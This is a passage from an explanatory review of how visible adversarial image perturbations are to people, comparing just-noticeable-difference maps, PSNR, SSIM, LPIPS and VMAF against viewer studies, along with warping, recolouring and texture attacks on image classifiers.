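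The pattern holds a value between −1 and 1 for each colour value in the picture, and the software adjusts it until it has the desired effect on the model. α sets the overall strength. With the usual α of 3 and the colour adjustment, green values can change by at most 1.1 steps on the grey wall and 4.8 on the gravel, and blue values by at most 5.7 on the wall and 24.6 on the gravel. The average PSNR over 10,000 pictures was 43.8 decibels.

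### The same error on a half-flat picture

Suppose the left half of a grey picture is a plain wall and the right half is gravel, and people notice noise above 3 steps on the wall and 13 steps on the gravel. An attacker could add or subtract 4 steps at every pixel, which gives an MSE of 16. Changing the wall by 1 step and the gravel by 5.6 gives about the same MSE, because 1² and 5.6² average about 16. So does changing the wall by 5.6 steps and the gravel by 1.

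| Noise | Wall (steps) | Gravel (steps) | PSNR | Share of the limit on the wall | Share of the limit on the gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4 | 4 | 36.1 | 133% | 31% |
| Follows the texture | 1 | 5.6 | 36.1 | 33% | 43% |
| Avoids the texture | 5.6 | 1 | 36.1 | 186% | 8% |

By this map, people should see the even noise on the wall and completely miss the noise that follows the texture. The two uneven versions contain exactly the same changes in different places, so PSNR and every pixel norm are the same for both, but on the map the one that follows the texture is far below the visible limit and the other is far above it. A budget also gets the comparison wrong, because a cap of 5 steps would allow the visible even noise and reject the hidden noise.

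The map also shows how much more noise a textured picture can hide. Uniform noise must stay within 3 steps everywhere to be invisible on the wall, which gives a PSNR of 38.6 decibels. Noise that reaches the visibility limit in both halves of the picture has a PSNR of 28.6 decibels, which means about ten times the squared error.

### A beach scene with two kinds of noise

Fernandez and colleagues compared the two approaches on one photograph with sea and sky. With a budget of 4/255, noise of nearly even strength gave a PSNR of 36.4 decibels and was visible in the sea and sky. With the map, individual values changed by up to 23 steps and the PSNR fell to 34.4 decibels, but the noise was much harder to see.

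This is their own judgment of a single picture, and no other viewers rated it. It is still a useful example because the noise that looks worse scores better on both PSNR and the budget.

### What ten volunteers thought of it

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, asked viewers about the same idea. They started from three attacks, FGSM, MIM and DIM, that spread their noise evenly at a budget of 14 steps. MIM repeats FGSM's update several times and carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. DIM also transforms the picture at random before each update, so that the noise works on more models.

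Researchers made two new versions of each attack. One scaled the noise with a map of brightness and texture. The other used a frequency map, which sets a separate limit for each scale of pattern, as Deng and Karam's method does. They adjusted the strengths until all versions of an attack misled six other models about equally often on average.

Ten volunteers then saw each altered picture beside its original for two seconds and rated the distortion from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible). Each version had 50 pictures.

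| Attack | Average success | Even noise | Brightness and texture map | Frequency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28–30% | 1.79 | 2.88 | 3.79 |
| MIM | 39–40% | 2.12 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| DIM | 50–51% | 2.15 | 3.15 | 3.58 |

The maps raised the mean rating by at least a full point in every case. The study had only ten participants, and Wang and colleagues don't describe them, but the gains are large and all three attacks showed them.

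The volunteers evidently still saw the noise from the brightness and texture map, since a rating of 3 on this scale means fair quality with acceptable distortion. That isn't surprising, because Wang and colleagues multiplied the map by 2.2 to 2.35 to keep the attacks strong, which allowed the noise to exceed the estimated limits.

The frequency map did best, but it also moves noise to scales that people see poorly, so its gain reflects both contrast sensitivity and masking. The other map gives better evidence of how the noise's location affects its visibility, but the versions matched in attack success and not in MSE, so part of the gain may come from a smaller total error.

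Although the average success rates matched, the rates on some classifiers differed. With the frequency map, DIM's success rate fell from 74% to 61% on one ordinary classifier and rose from 32% to 49% on one trained to resist attacks.

### Single pixels on very small pictures

Liu and colleagues' GreedyFool usually changes one or two pixels, sometimes by more than 200 steps, and chooses them by texture, local brightness and colour. The test used 15 pictures from CIFAR-10. Each attack altered every picture ten times, targeting a different category each time, which made 150 altered pictures per attack. Sixty participants, the largest group of viewers in these studies, had five seconds to score each altered picture from 0 (no difference from the original) to 10 (completely different).

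GreedyFool had the lowest average score in all ten categories. The other two attacks were the one-pixel attack, which ignores how people see and had the highest score in most categories, and Luo and colleagues' 2018 attack, which considers texture but not brightness or colour. The ranking suggests that accounting for each additional feature of human vision helps hide the noise. But the three attacks also differ in how they search for pixels and how much they change them, and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels have little texture to hide noise in.

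### An invisible patch

*IAP*, an attack from 2025, hides much more noise. It alters a square of 84 by 84 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224, or 14% of the picture, with no limit on how much the pixels change. Viewers picked out only 4.2% of its pictures, compared with 94.5% for MPGD, which adds ordinary PGD noise of up to 16 steps inside a square.

IAP hides its patch in three ways:

- It looks for a good place. A heat map shows which parts of the picture drive the model's answer, and the software divides this by an estimate of how easily people see changes there. It then chooses the square with the highest total, where a change affects the model strongly and attracts little notice.
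- It puts larger changes on textured pixels within the square and penalises changes on smooth ones.
- It keeps each pixel's basic colour and changes mainly how bright or strong that colour is. A green leaf gets lighter and darker green specks, not red and blue ones.

Each of the 28 participants saw ten pairs from each attack, so IAP's 4.2% is about 12 correct answers out of 280. The participants had a machine-learning background and 82% knew about adversarial images, so they should have been better than most people at spotting the noise. However, the obvious MPGD squares may have led them to look for the wrong thing. A few answered that both pictures in an IAP pair were altered. The study's explanation is that they grew more suspicious over repeated comparisons.

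The gap between 4.2% and 94.5% is far too large to be due to sampling chance. But the attacks differ in where they place the noise, how they use texture and how they treat colour, and the viewer test doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The test also compared IAP with a concentrated square of noise, so how IAP compares with faint noise over the whole picture remains open.

### Edges are not texture

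Brightness changes sharply both in gravel and along the outline of a roof against the sky. People are more likely to notice noise on the outline, because it is regular and has smooth areas on both sides. A map based only on how sharply brightness changes sets a high noise limit for both.

IAP reduces this problem by measuring how much the values vary along the row and along the column, and using the smaller of the two. At the upright edge of a building, the values vary along the row but hardly at all down the column, so the edge counts as smooth. In gravel, they vary in both directions. They also vary in both directions at a slanted roof line, so IAP can mistake it for texture.

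### Pictures with nowhere to hide noise

Texture-following noise works best in pictures that have both smooth and busy areas. Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022), in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images Using Perceptual Distance Minimization*, multiplied the noise at each pixel by a measure of the local variation. They saw clear improvements in pictures with a plain sky, wall or sea behind the subject. A picture of a flag hardly improved because nearly all of it was flat, and the narrow busy part couldn't hold enough noise. A picture of an umbrella also hardly improved, because it was busy nearly everywhere and the even noise was already fairly well hidden.

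Drawings and cartoons that artists want to protect from imitation are a practical case. Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, combined several maps with other quality controls and added them to existing protection tools. One of these was PhotoGuard, which adds noise that disrupts how a generator encodes a picture. They measured the damage with DISTS, where lower is better, and kept the protection about equally strong:

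| Pictures | PhotoGuard | PhotoGuard with the added controls |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.181 | 0.158 |
| Cartoon faces | 0.249 | 0.206 |

The cartoons also improved with the extra controls, but they still scored worse than the paintings did without them. Without the controls, the noise left marks on the characters' faces, which are often large areas of one colour.

Sixty people also compared protected pictures with and without the controls in an A/B test, with the original as a reference. Ahn and colleagues report that the answers confirmed the improvement. The controls include more than the maps, so the result can't be credited to texture alone.

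Limiting the noise to a small busy area doesn't protect an artist's style, because a generator can still learn it from the untouched parts. Ahn and colleagues found this when the noise covered only the face or the centre of a picture, so they keep some noise everywhere and use the maps only to vary its strength.

### What hiding the noise costs the attacker

Models often react to noise in smooth areas too, so removing it weakens the attack. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, used a map to scale the noise of two attacks and measured how often the models still recognised the pictures. A higher rate means a weaker attack. The budget was 51 steps, far more than most attacks use.

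| Pictures | FGSM, even | FGSM, scaled | Repeated FGSM, even | Repeated FGSM, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 12.9% | 29.5% | 5.7% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0% | 9.2% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet subset | 43.6% | 58.5% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The loss was greatest on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes on plain backgrounds, where the map left noise mainly along the outlines. With the repeated attack, the loss on the other two sets was small. Zhang and colleagues' method keeps the full noise budget in the busiest place and reduces it everywhere else, so some of the loss comes from having less noise overall.

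An attacker can recover the lost strength by raising the noise level. Karli and colleagues did this until the scaled attack succeeded as often as the even one. For a repeated FGSM attack that misled a standard classifier 70% of the time, the scaled noise was about 29% larger by L2, but its LPIPS was a quarter lower. They did not test human viewers, and LPIPS may be a poor measure here. Fernandez and colleagues found that at such low levels of distortion, it captured the effects of texture and brightness less well than a map did.

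Ahn and colleagues compared protective noise scaled with their maps to noise scaled with a random mask, which weakened it by a similar amount but in arbitrary places. DISTS, a computed score, was nearly the same for both (0.171 with the maps and 0.170 with the random mask), so much of the improvement in such scores may come from weaker noise rather than from hiding it in texture. The maps did protect the paintings better than the random mask, perhaps because the textured areas hold much of an artist's style.

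### Maps made for compression

Just-noticeable-difference maps come from research on compressing images and video. The one that Fernandez and colleagues use dates back to work from 1995. Compression software uses such maps to choose where to discard detail without bothering viewers, and a rough estimate is good enough for that. But an attack pushes every pixel towards the limit at the same time, with a pattern that the map's designers never tested.

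The map limits the strength of the noise regardless of its pattern. On a middle-grey wall, it allows changes of 3 steps whether they form fine grain or broad bands. But on a plain background, people can see stripes of the most visible width when the change is one step or less, so a banded pattern of 2 steps that the map allows could still be visible on the wall. Fernandez and colleagues noticed that their own noise formed a regular pattern, because the software shrinks each picture before the model processes it. They found the noise very hard to see at their usual strength.

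The formulas also leave out viewing distance. Gravel looks like dense texture when a photograph fills a small part of the screen. When someone enlarges it, each stone becomes a smooth surface several pixels wide, and noise that was hidden among the stones can become visible on them. A map calculated from neighbouring pixels would adapt to the enlarged picture only if someone recomputed it, and by then the noise has already been added.

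## What SSIM and LPIPS add, and where they go wrong

PSNR gives noise on a plain wall the same score as equally strong noise on gravel. SSIM and LPIPS come closer to human judgment because they take the noise's surroundings into account. SSIM applies a short formula to small windows of the picture, and LPIPS uses a neural network trained to recognise objects.

### How SSIM works

SSIM slides a small window over both pictures and compares their contents at each position. Call the window in the original x and the same window in the altered picture y. For each, the software calculates the mean μ and the variance σ², which is larger when the values differ more. It also calculates the covariance σxy, which measures how far the two windows get lighter and darker together. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) writes out the three comparisons:

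brightness = (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

contrast = (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

structure = (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃)

Each equals 1 when the windows are identical. The constants prevent division by a number close to zero. For 8-bit pictures, C₁ is usually (0.01 × 255)², or 6.5, and C₂ is (0.03 × 255)², or 58.5. C₃ is half of C₂, which lets the top of the contrast term cancel the bottom of the structure term. Multiplying all three then gives the usual formula:

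SSIM = (2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂) / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows.

Now add random grain with a variance of N to a window with a variance of V. The grain goes up as often as down, so the mean stays the same and the brightness term is 1. The grain is unrelated to the picture, so the covariance is still V, and the variance of the altered window is V + N. The formula becomes:

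SSIM = (2V + 58.5) / (2V + N + 58.5)

Grain that moves every value up or down by 4 steps has a variance of 16. On a flat wall, V is 0 and SSIM is 58.5 / 74.5 = 0.785. On gravel, where V is 400 (a standard deviation of 20 steps), SSIM is 858.5 / 874.5 = 0.982. PSNR is 36.1 decibels in both places, but the grain lowers SSIM about 12 times as much on the wall as on the gravel. SSIM therefore includes a rough form of contrast masking.

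This is enough to separate the three versions of the half-wall, half-gravel picture that all had a PSNR of 36.1:

| Noise | SSIM on the wall | SSIM on the gravel | SSIM of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.785 | 0.982 | 0.884 |
| Follows the texture | 0.983 | 0.965 | 0.974 |
| Avoids the texture | 0.651 | 0.999 | 0.825 |

The order agrees with the just-noticeable-difference map.

### Where SSIM goes wrong

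Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, tested 34 scores the way vision scientists test people. They applied each score to a faint striped patch, either on plain grey or on top of a stronger pattern, and checked whether its output followed the contrast that people need to see the patch. In the numbers below, 1 would be a perfect match to human vision. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that also compares shrunken copies of the pictures, and AlexNet and VGG are two networks that LPIPS can use.

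| Score | Patch on plain grey | Patch on stripes | Patch on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.469 |
| SSIM | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.569 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.682 | 0.559 | 0.535 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.393 | 0.879 | 0.839 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 0.291 | 0.616 | 0.903 |

SSIM did only slightly better than PSNR on the two masking tests, and Hammou and colleagues conclude that it shows little sensitivity to masking. The constant C₂ may be part of the reason. Texture must have a standard deviation of about 5.4 steps, where 2V reaches C₂ (58.5), to halve SSIM's penalty for faint grain. Weaker texture can hide noise from people, but SSIM barely allows for it.

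On plain grey, SSIM did much worse than PSNR because it is most sensitive to the finest patterns, while people see medium ones best. This is probably because SSIM uses a small window. A blotch much wider than the window changes every pixel in the window by nearly the same amount, so only the brightness term reacts. Raising every pixel in a middle-grey window by 4 steps gives an SSIM of 0.9995, against 0.785 for grain with the same PSNR. This may be why Oh and colleagues' coarse noise on faces scored slightly better than fine noise on SSIM. MS-SSIM reduces the problem because it also compares shrunken copies of the images, in which a broad blotch becomes a small one.

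Averaging over windows causes another error. The earlier comparison used two noisy versions of a plain grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels. One had 4 steps of grain everywhere, and the other had 16 steps of grain inside a single 64-by-64 square. SSIM is 0.785 for the even grain. For the other version, it is 0.186 inside the square, but the square covers a sixteenth of the picture and the rest is untouched, so the average is 0.949. SSIM therefore rates the picture with the obvious noisy square as much closer to the original. The loss in any one window levels off as noise grows, so an attacker can reduce the effect on the score by concentrating the noise in a few windows.

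Like PSNR and most other scores, SSIM ignores viewing distance. Hammou and colleagues had to assume about 60 pixels per degree of the visual field to compare these scores with human data. *Enhancing image quality prediction with self-supervised visual masking* (2023) trains a network to predict masking and notes that the model holds only for the set-up in which people rated the training pictures.

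### How LPIPS works

LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and co-workers introduced in 2018, starts from a network that was trained to sort photographs into categories. Such a network processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, and at each position a list of numbers called activations, which record how strongly the picture there matches various patterns. Early layers respond to simple things such as edges and colours, later ones to larger and more complex shapes. The German organisation appliedAI sets out the calculation, which goes as follows:

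1. Run both pictures through the network and keep the activations from several layers. With AlexNet, software usually keeps five.
2. At each position, divide the list of activations by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares. Afterwards only the proportions between the activations matter.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
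4. Average these sums over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula, with ŷ and ŷ₀ for the normalised lists, w for the weights, and H and W for the height and width of layer l's grid:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕᵥ − ŷ₀ₗₕᵥ)‖²

The inner sum runs over rows h and columns v, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists item by item.

Suppose a layer has only two activations at each position, and at one position in the original they are (3, 4). Their length is 5, so the normalised list is (0.6, 0.8). If noise changes the activations to (4, 3), the normalised list becomes (0.8, 0.6). The differences are 0.2 and −0.2, so with weights of 1 the position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If noise doubles both activations to (6, 8), the normalised list stays the same and the position contributes nothing.

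Software adjusted the weights in LPIPS to match human choices as often as possible. People saw a 64-pixel-wide patch of a photograph with two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Perfect agreement is impossible because people disagree among themselves. If 80% choose one version, a viewer picked at random agrees with another 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which is the score appliedAI gives for human performance on such a patch. On choices not used for fitting, LPIPS agreed with people more often than SSIM or L2 did.

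These choices show which of two damaged patches looks worse, but not whether anyone would notice the damage, which is what an attacker wants to know.

### The evidence in favour of LPIPS

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested LPIPS on adversarial images made from photographs in 100 ImageNet categories. It used seven attacks, each at three strengths. Three added noise with a limit on L-infinity, on L2 or on changes to the numbers that JPEG compression stores. One warped the picture slightly and one shifted its colours. The paper introduced the last two, PPGD and LPA, which can change the picture in any way that keeps its LPIPS distance from the original within a limit.

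Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, saw the original and the altered picture in random order, each for one second with a quarter of a second of blank screen between them. They then said whether the two were the same or different. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They also included pairs of identical pictures, which people called different only 4.1% of the time. The table gives the share of "different" answers for each attack:

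| Attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 steps) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (600, 1,200 and 2,400) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Across attacks, the average LPIPS distance with AlexNet had the highest correlation with how often people noticed the change, 0.94, ahead of both SSIM and L2. LPIPS with ResNet-50, a newer and deeper network, came close. Even untrained networks with random weights did better than L2, probably because any such network combines neighbouring pixels before the pictures are compared, so the arrangement of a change affects the result.

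This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare very different attacks. The L2 distance for a slight warp is very large because every edge moves, but LPIPS distances were similar for attacks that people noticed about equally often.

However, the correlation of 0.94 was calculated from averages for groups of pictures, with about 130 pairs in each group if they were evenly divided. It therefore doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the noise in a single photograph. None of the seven attacks was confined to a small part of the picture. The attacks also targeted classifiers trained to resist that kind of attack, and noise made against ordinary classifiers may look different.

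### Where LPIPS goes wrong

LPIPS averages over positions, as SSIM does over windows, so a large clean area can hide a local defect. If a noisy square covering a sixteenth of the picture has an LPIPS of 0.4 and the rest is untouched, the whole picture scores about 0.025. That is below the limit of 0.03 at which 94% of the artists in the Glaze survey were willing to post the protected picture, even though a viewer may still notice the square. Averaging dilutes the defect a little less in the later layers, because each position there covers a large part of the picture.

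The data used to fit the LPIPS weights are another source of error. Zhang and co-workers distorted their patches with blur, compression, random noise, shifts and the flaws of image-processing networks. These distortions rarely resemble adversarial noise, which follows a classifier's gradient. The patches were also small, so nobody judged how noise in one corner affects the impression of a whole picture.

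The most specific problem is that adversarial noise is designed to disturb networks like the one inside LPIPS. appliedAI used photographs from ten ImageNet categories to test how much this matters. They made PGD noise against a VGG classifier at a budget of 0.05, about 13 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, and it misled the classifier on 99% of the pictures. They then added the noise from one photograph to another. The transplanted noise was equally strong and looked much the same, but the classifier failed on only 7% of the pictures.

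If LPIPS measured only what people see, the two groups should score about the same. With VGG inside LPIPS, the adversarial pictures tended to score higher, with an average gap of 0.181 between the two sets of scores. With AlexNet the gap was only 0.005, so this noise hardly disturbed a different network. But another type of attack, which limits how far brightness can move from one pixel to its neighbours, did shift the scores with other networks. At a very small budget, its pictures scored lower than those with transplanted noise, so adversarial noise can either raise or lower LPIPS scores.

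One weakness of the comparison, which appliedAI acknowledges, is that noise made for one photograph may be easier to see on another, for instance if it was hidden in leaves and is moved onto sky. appliedAI also had no viewers rate the pictures. Even so, the nearly identical scores with AlexNet suggest that moving the noise made little difference in itself, and that most of the gap with VGG comes from the attack. Choosing a network unrelated to the one under attack reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

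An LPIPS distance can be far out of proportion to the size of a change. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) gives an example from attacks on programs that detect AI-generated pictures. Such a program compresses a picture with an image generator's own software and rebuilds it. If the picture comes back almost unchanged, it probably came from that generator. One attack disturbs the compressed version, and the other directly raises the LPIPS distance between the picture and its rebuilt copy.

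At a budget of 3 steps, SSIM between the original and altered pictures was about 0.96 for both attacks, but LPIPS was 0.24 for the first and 0.38 for the second. JPEG compression had lower LPIPS scores, although Demchenko and colleagues observe that it causes significant artifacts. Noise of 3 steps is faint, and in Laidlaw and colleagues' study people noticed L-infinity noise of 2 to 4 steps in only 7% to 11% of pairs. The LPIPS ranking, which puts the JPEG pictures closer to the originals than the attacked ones, is therefore probably wrong here. However, no viewers compared the JPEG and attacked pictures, so the evidence against LPIPS is the researchers' own impression of the JPEG versions.

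### Masking at small distortions

Fernandez and colleagues found that, at small distortions, LPIPS captures texture and brightness less well than a map does. This seems to contradict Hammou and colleagues, who found LPIPS among the best scores on masking.

Both can be right if LPIPS reflects the general effect of masking but misjudges the point at which a faint change becomes visible. Hammou and colleagues found signs of this. On plain grey, LPIPS with AlexNet matched human vision slightly less well than PSNR did. People see a faint pattern more easily when it lies on a matching, barely visible pattern, and LPIPS reproduces this effect, but at higher contrasts than in people. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared several scores with people's visibility thresholds for changes such as shifting or rotating a photograph. None of the scores,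 including SSIM and LPIPS, matched all the thresholds.

Attackers usually work near the limit of visibility, where LPIPS is least reliable. It is probably better at ranking changes that people can see.

### What would make the studies comparable

The studies that support LPIPS and those that criticise it differ in too many ways to compare their numbers directly. Even their LPIPS scores are on different scales. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the learned weights and take the square root of the total, so a distance of 0.5 in their study corresponds to 0.25 without the root. They also found that distances tend to be about twice as large with AlexNet as with ResNet-50. A limit of 0.5 in one paper and 0.05 in another may therefore differ by much less than a factor of ten.

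The viewers also had different tasks. At a budget of 8 steps, Laidlaw and colleagues' workers saw each picture in a pair for one second and called 39% of pairs different. Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw examples of the noise first, then judged each bird photograph on its own, and recognised the noise over 80% of the time at the same budget.

To settle how well LPIPS works for faint noise, researchers would need to calculate every score on the same altered pictures at the same size, with noise strengths just below and just above the visible limit. They would need to publish the network and the exact version of LPIPS they used. They would also need to record viewers' answers for each picture, the screen, the viewing distance and the viewing time. Laidlaw and colleagues have already released their picture pairs and the answers, so anyone could run a just-noticeable-difference map or a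 newer score on them, but the online workers' screens and viewing distances would remain unknown.

### When two samples of the same noise look alike

PSNR and SSIM compare pictures position by position, which fails for texture. Two photographs of the same wall, taken a second apart in dim light, have different grain at every pixel but look the same unless you compare individual specks.

Suppose the grain in each photograph has a variance of N. The mean squared error between either photograph and a clean one is N, but the error between the two photographs is 2N, because their grain is independent. Replacing the grain with an equivalent sample therefore gives a PSNR 3 decibels lower than removing it, although a viewer would notice the removal more easily. If the photographs show a flat wall, the SSIM between them is 58.5 / (2N + 58.5), which is 0.65 when N is 16 and 0.07 when N is 400.

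Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, ran into this problem with real cameras. They wanted to add artificial noise to clean photographs to match the noise of an iPhone or a Sony camera, and needed a score for how close they came. They first compared pairs of real noisy shots taken with identical settings, which ought to count as a match. At high light sensitivity, SSIM was close to 0. PSNR ranged from −69 to below −80 decibels. The normal formula can't give negative values, since even a black picture compared with a white one scores 0. The numbers would make sense if the software treated 16-bit pixels, which run up to 65,535, as if their maximum were 1. The correct PSNR would then be about 27 decibels at best and below 16 at worst.

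LPIPS consistently rated the pairs of real shots as similar, and Bhatt and Kaiser used it to judge their artificial noise. They took the LPIPS distance between two real shots as the zero point, so the score measured how much further the artificial noise was from a real shot than a second real shot was. LPIPS probably does better because its later layers respond to what a whole neighbourhood looks like. Bhatt and Kaiser did not check the ranking with viewers.

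A low PSNR doesn't always mean that an adversarial change is visible. If an attacker replaced the grain in a night photograph with adversarial grain of the same strength and coarseness, a viewer who saw only the result would have little reason to suspect it, though the same grain would look wrong on a clean studio portrait.

### When an attack aims at the score

A score that matches viewers' judgments of ordinary pictures can stop matching them once software alters the pictures to raise it. Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, showed this with VMAF, a score widely used to check the quality of compressed video. VMAF is normally capped at 100, and good pictures score about 85 to 95. They removed the cap and used the score's gradient to alter the pixels of video frames so that VMAF rose as far as possible.

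Changing each pixel by at most one step raised the VMAF score by up to 10 points. When the limit was a PSNR of at least 40 decibels, one picture scored 134. Allowing more noise raised VMAF further, even as PSNR fell. At around 30 decibels, artefacts were plainly visible but the scores were very high. The changes mostly sharpened edges and increased local contrast, which VMAF is known to reward.

Kuznetsov and colleagues also tried the reverse, changing random noise or a heavily compressed picture until VMAF reached 100, a score that should mean the picture matches the original. The results had far too much medium and fine detail.

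Optimisation changes a picture in whatever ways improve its score. Some of these changes make the picture look better to people, while others improve the score only because it differs from human judgement. Earlier evidence that the score agrees with viewers doesn't cover pictures with the second kind of change, because ordinary compression or blur almost never produces them.

LPIPS has the same weakness, since a limit of 0.5 didn't guarantee one level of visibility. PPGD and LPA both work under an LPIPS limit. At 0.5, people noticed the changes in 9% of PPGD's pictures and 27% of LPA's. LPA was also the stronger attack, misleading a resistant classifier 98% of the time, compared with 69% for PPGD. PPGD stayed further below the limit, which may explain part of the gap in visibility.

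Papers on protecting photographs often cite as evidence a score that their software was trained to improve. *NullSwap* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alters a face so that face-swapping software can't copy the person's identity. The network's training penalised the squared pixel error and the LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet. The altered test pictures had a PSNR of 41.3 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.0049, compared with 38.1 to 39.4 decibels and 0.020 to 0.051 for four older methods.

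These numbers show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence that people will find NullSwap's pictures cleaner. Its SSIM of 0.986, against at most 0.954 for the others, is slightly stronger evidence because SSIM wasn't a training target. But SSIM isn't independent of the training, since reducing the squared error usually raises it too.

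## Changes of colour and shape

Most of the perturbations described so far add something that was not in the scene, such as grain, blotches or stripes. An attacker can also change the scene itself by recolouring an umbrella, giving a wall another texture or shifting an outline slightly. These changes can have a very large MSE and still look natural.

### Why a tiny movement has a high MSE

MSE compares each pixel with the one at the same position, so it treats any movement as a change of colour. Suppose the left half of a 256 by 256 picture is black and the right half white. Moving the border by one pixel changes every value in a single column by 255 steps. The MSE is 254, the PSNR is 24.1 decibels, and L-infinity is at its maximum. Grain of 8 steps over the whole picture has a PSNR of 30.1 decibels, a smaller error by this measure, but is much easier to see.

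Shifting an ordinary photograph by one pixel produces an MSE of about 2V(1 − r), where V is the variance of the pixel values and r is the correlation between neighbouring pixels. If V is 2,500 and r is 0.95, the MSE is 250. Rotating a 256-pixel picture by one degree moves pixels at the edges by about two positions and those in the corners by about three, yet Borji points out that people hardly notice a slight rotation.

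Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, use small movements as an attack. For every pixel, their software chooses a displacement (Δu, Δv), which is the place in the original from which the pixel takes its colour. It looks for displacements that mislead the classifier while keeping this sum over neighbouring pixels p and q small:

Σ √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²)

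The sum is 0 if all pixels move together and grows when neighbouring pixels move differently. Keeping it small produces a smooth warp that bends outlines slightly without adding grain. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike.

In their viewer test, 93 people saw a warped picture beside its original for two seconds, then said which looked more realistic. They chose the warped one in 47.0% of 2,740 answers, compared with the 50% expected if they saw no difference. If people picked the original whenever they noticed the warp and guessed otherwise, they noticed it about 6% of the time. These warps only had to mislead an ordinary classifier. Misleading one trained to resist warping, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, probably takes stronger, more visible warps.

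### New colours and borrowed texture

Repainting an umbrella from blue (40, 80, 200) to red (200, 80, 40) changes two of its three colour values by 160 each. If the umbrella covers a tenth of the picture, the PSNR is 15.8 decibels. A viewer who cannot see the original has no reason to suspect the change, because umbrellas come in many colours, though the same change to a face would look plainly unnatural.

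*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) builds an attack called cAdv on this idea. cAdv keeps a photograph's brightness but recolours it with a neural network made for colouring black-and-white pictures. The network has learned which colours things usually have, and its colours are smooth within an object and stop at the outline.

The software steers the network with hints, which are spots of colour at chosen places, and adjusts them until the classifier makes a mistake. To keep the result believable, it divides the picture into eight areas and takes its starting hints from areas where the network predicts the colour with high confidence, such as a grey road. The colour of an umbrella can change more freely. Taking hints from more areas keeps the colours closer to the original. When Bhattad and colleagues altered the network itself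 instead of giving hints, a grey road turned blue and the classifier classified a car as a tench, a kind of fish.

Their other attack, tAdv, adds the surface texture of another photograph. Texture from a randomly chosen photograph left obvious marks. The results looked more natural when the software searched the category that the classifier was meant to output and used the photograph most similar to the one under attack.

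### Choosing the more realistic picture

Bhattad and colleagues tested both attacks on 598 online workers. Each trial showed an altered and an unaltered picture for three seconds, and the worker had up to five minutes to say which was realistic. At least ten people judged each pair. The preference score is the fraction of trials in which people chose the altered picture, so 0.5 means they couldn't tell altered pictures from real ones.

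For comparison, they included ordinary noise from a repeated version of FGSM, both at its usual strength and at a higher strength that brought its norm closer to those of their own attacks. The table converts their norms to steps on the 0 to 255 scale, assuming that their L2 norm is an average per value.

| Change | Largest change (steps) | Root mean squared change (steps) | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
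| Ordinary noise, faint | 13 | 8 | 0.497 |
| Ordinary noise, strong | 88 | 30 | 0.332 |
| Recolouring, many areas kept | 108 | 15 | 0.476 |
| Recolouring, few areas kept | 125 | 25 | 0.437 |
| Texture, weaker | 50 | 10 | 0.433 |
| Texture, stronger | 80 | 20 | 0.406 |

Enlarging the recolouring lowered its score only from 0.476 to 0.437, while strengthening ordinary noise lowered its score from 0.497 to 0.332. The stronger noise had a somewhat larger squared error than the enlarged recolouring, which explains part of the gap.

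The pairs probably mixed different photographs, since Bhattad and colleagues made 600 of them from 200 altered pictures. The scores for each category also suggest this. People chose recoloured pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 65% of the time and recoloured photocopiers 30% of the time. With faint ordinary noise, the figures were 75% and 27%. A liking for ducks couldn't have affected the choice if both pictures in a pair had shown the same thing. Such preferences pull the average towards 0.5 and make every attack look less visible than it is. The score for strong noise shows that the test could still detect obvious damage.

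### Rating pictures one at a time

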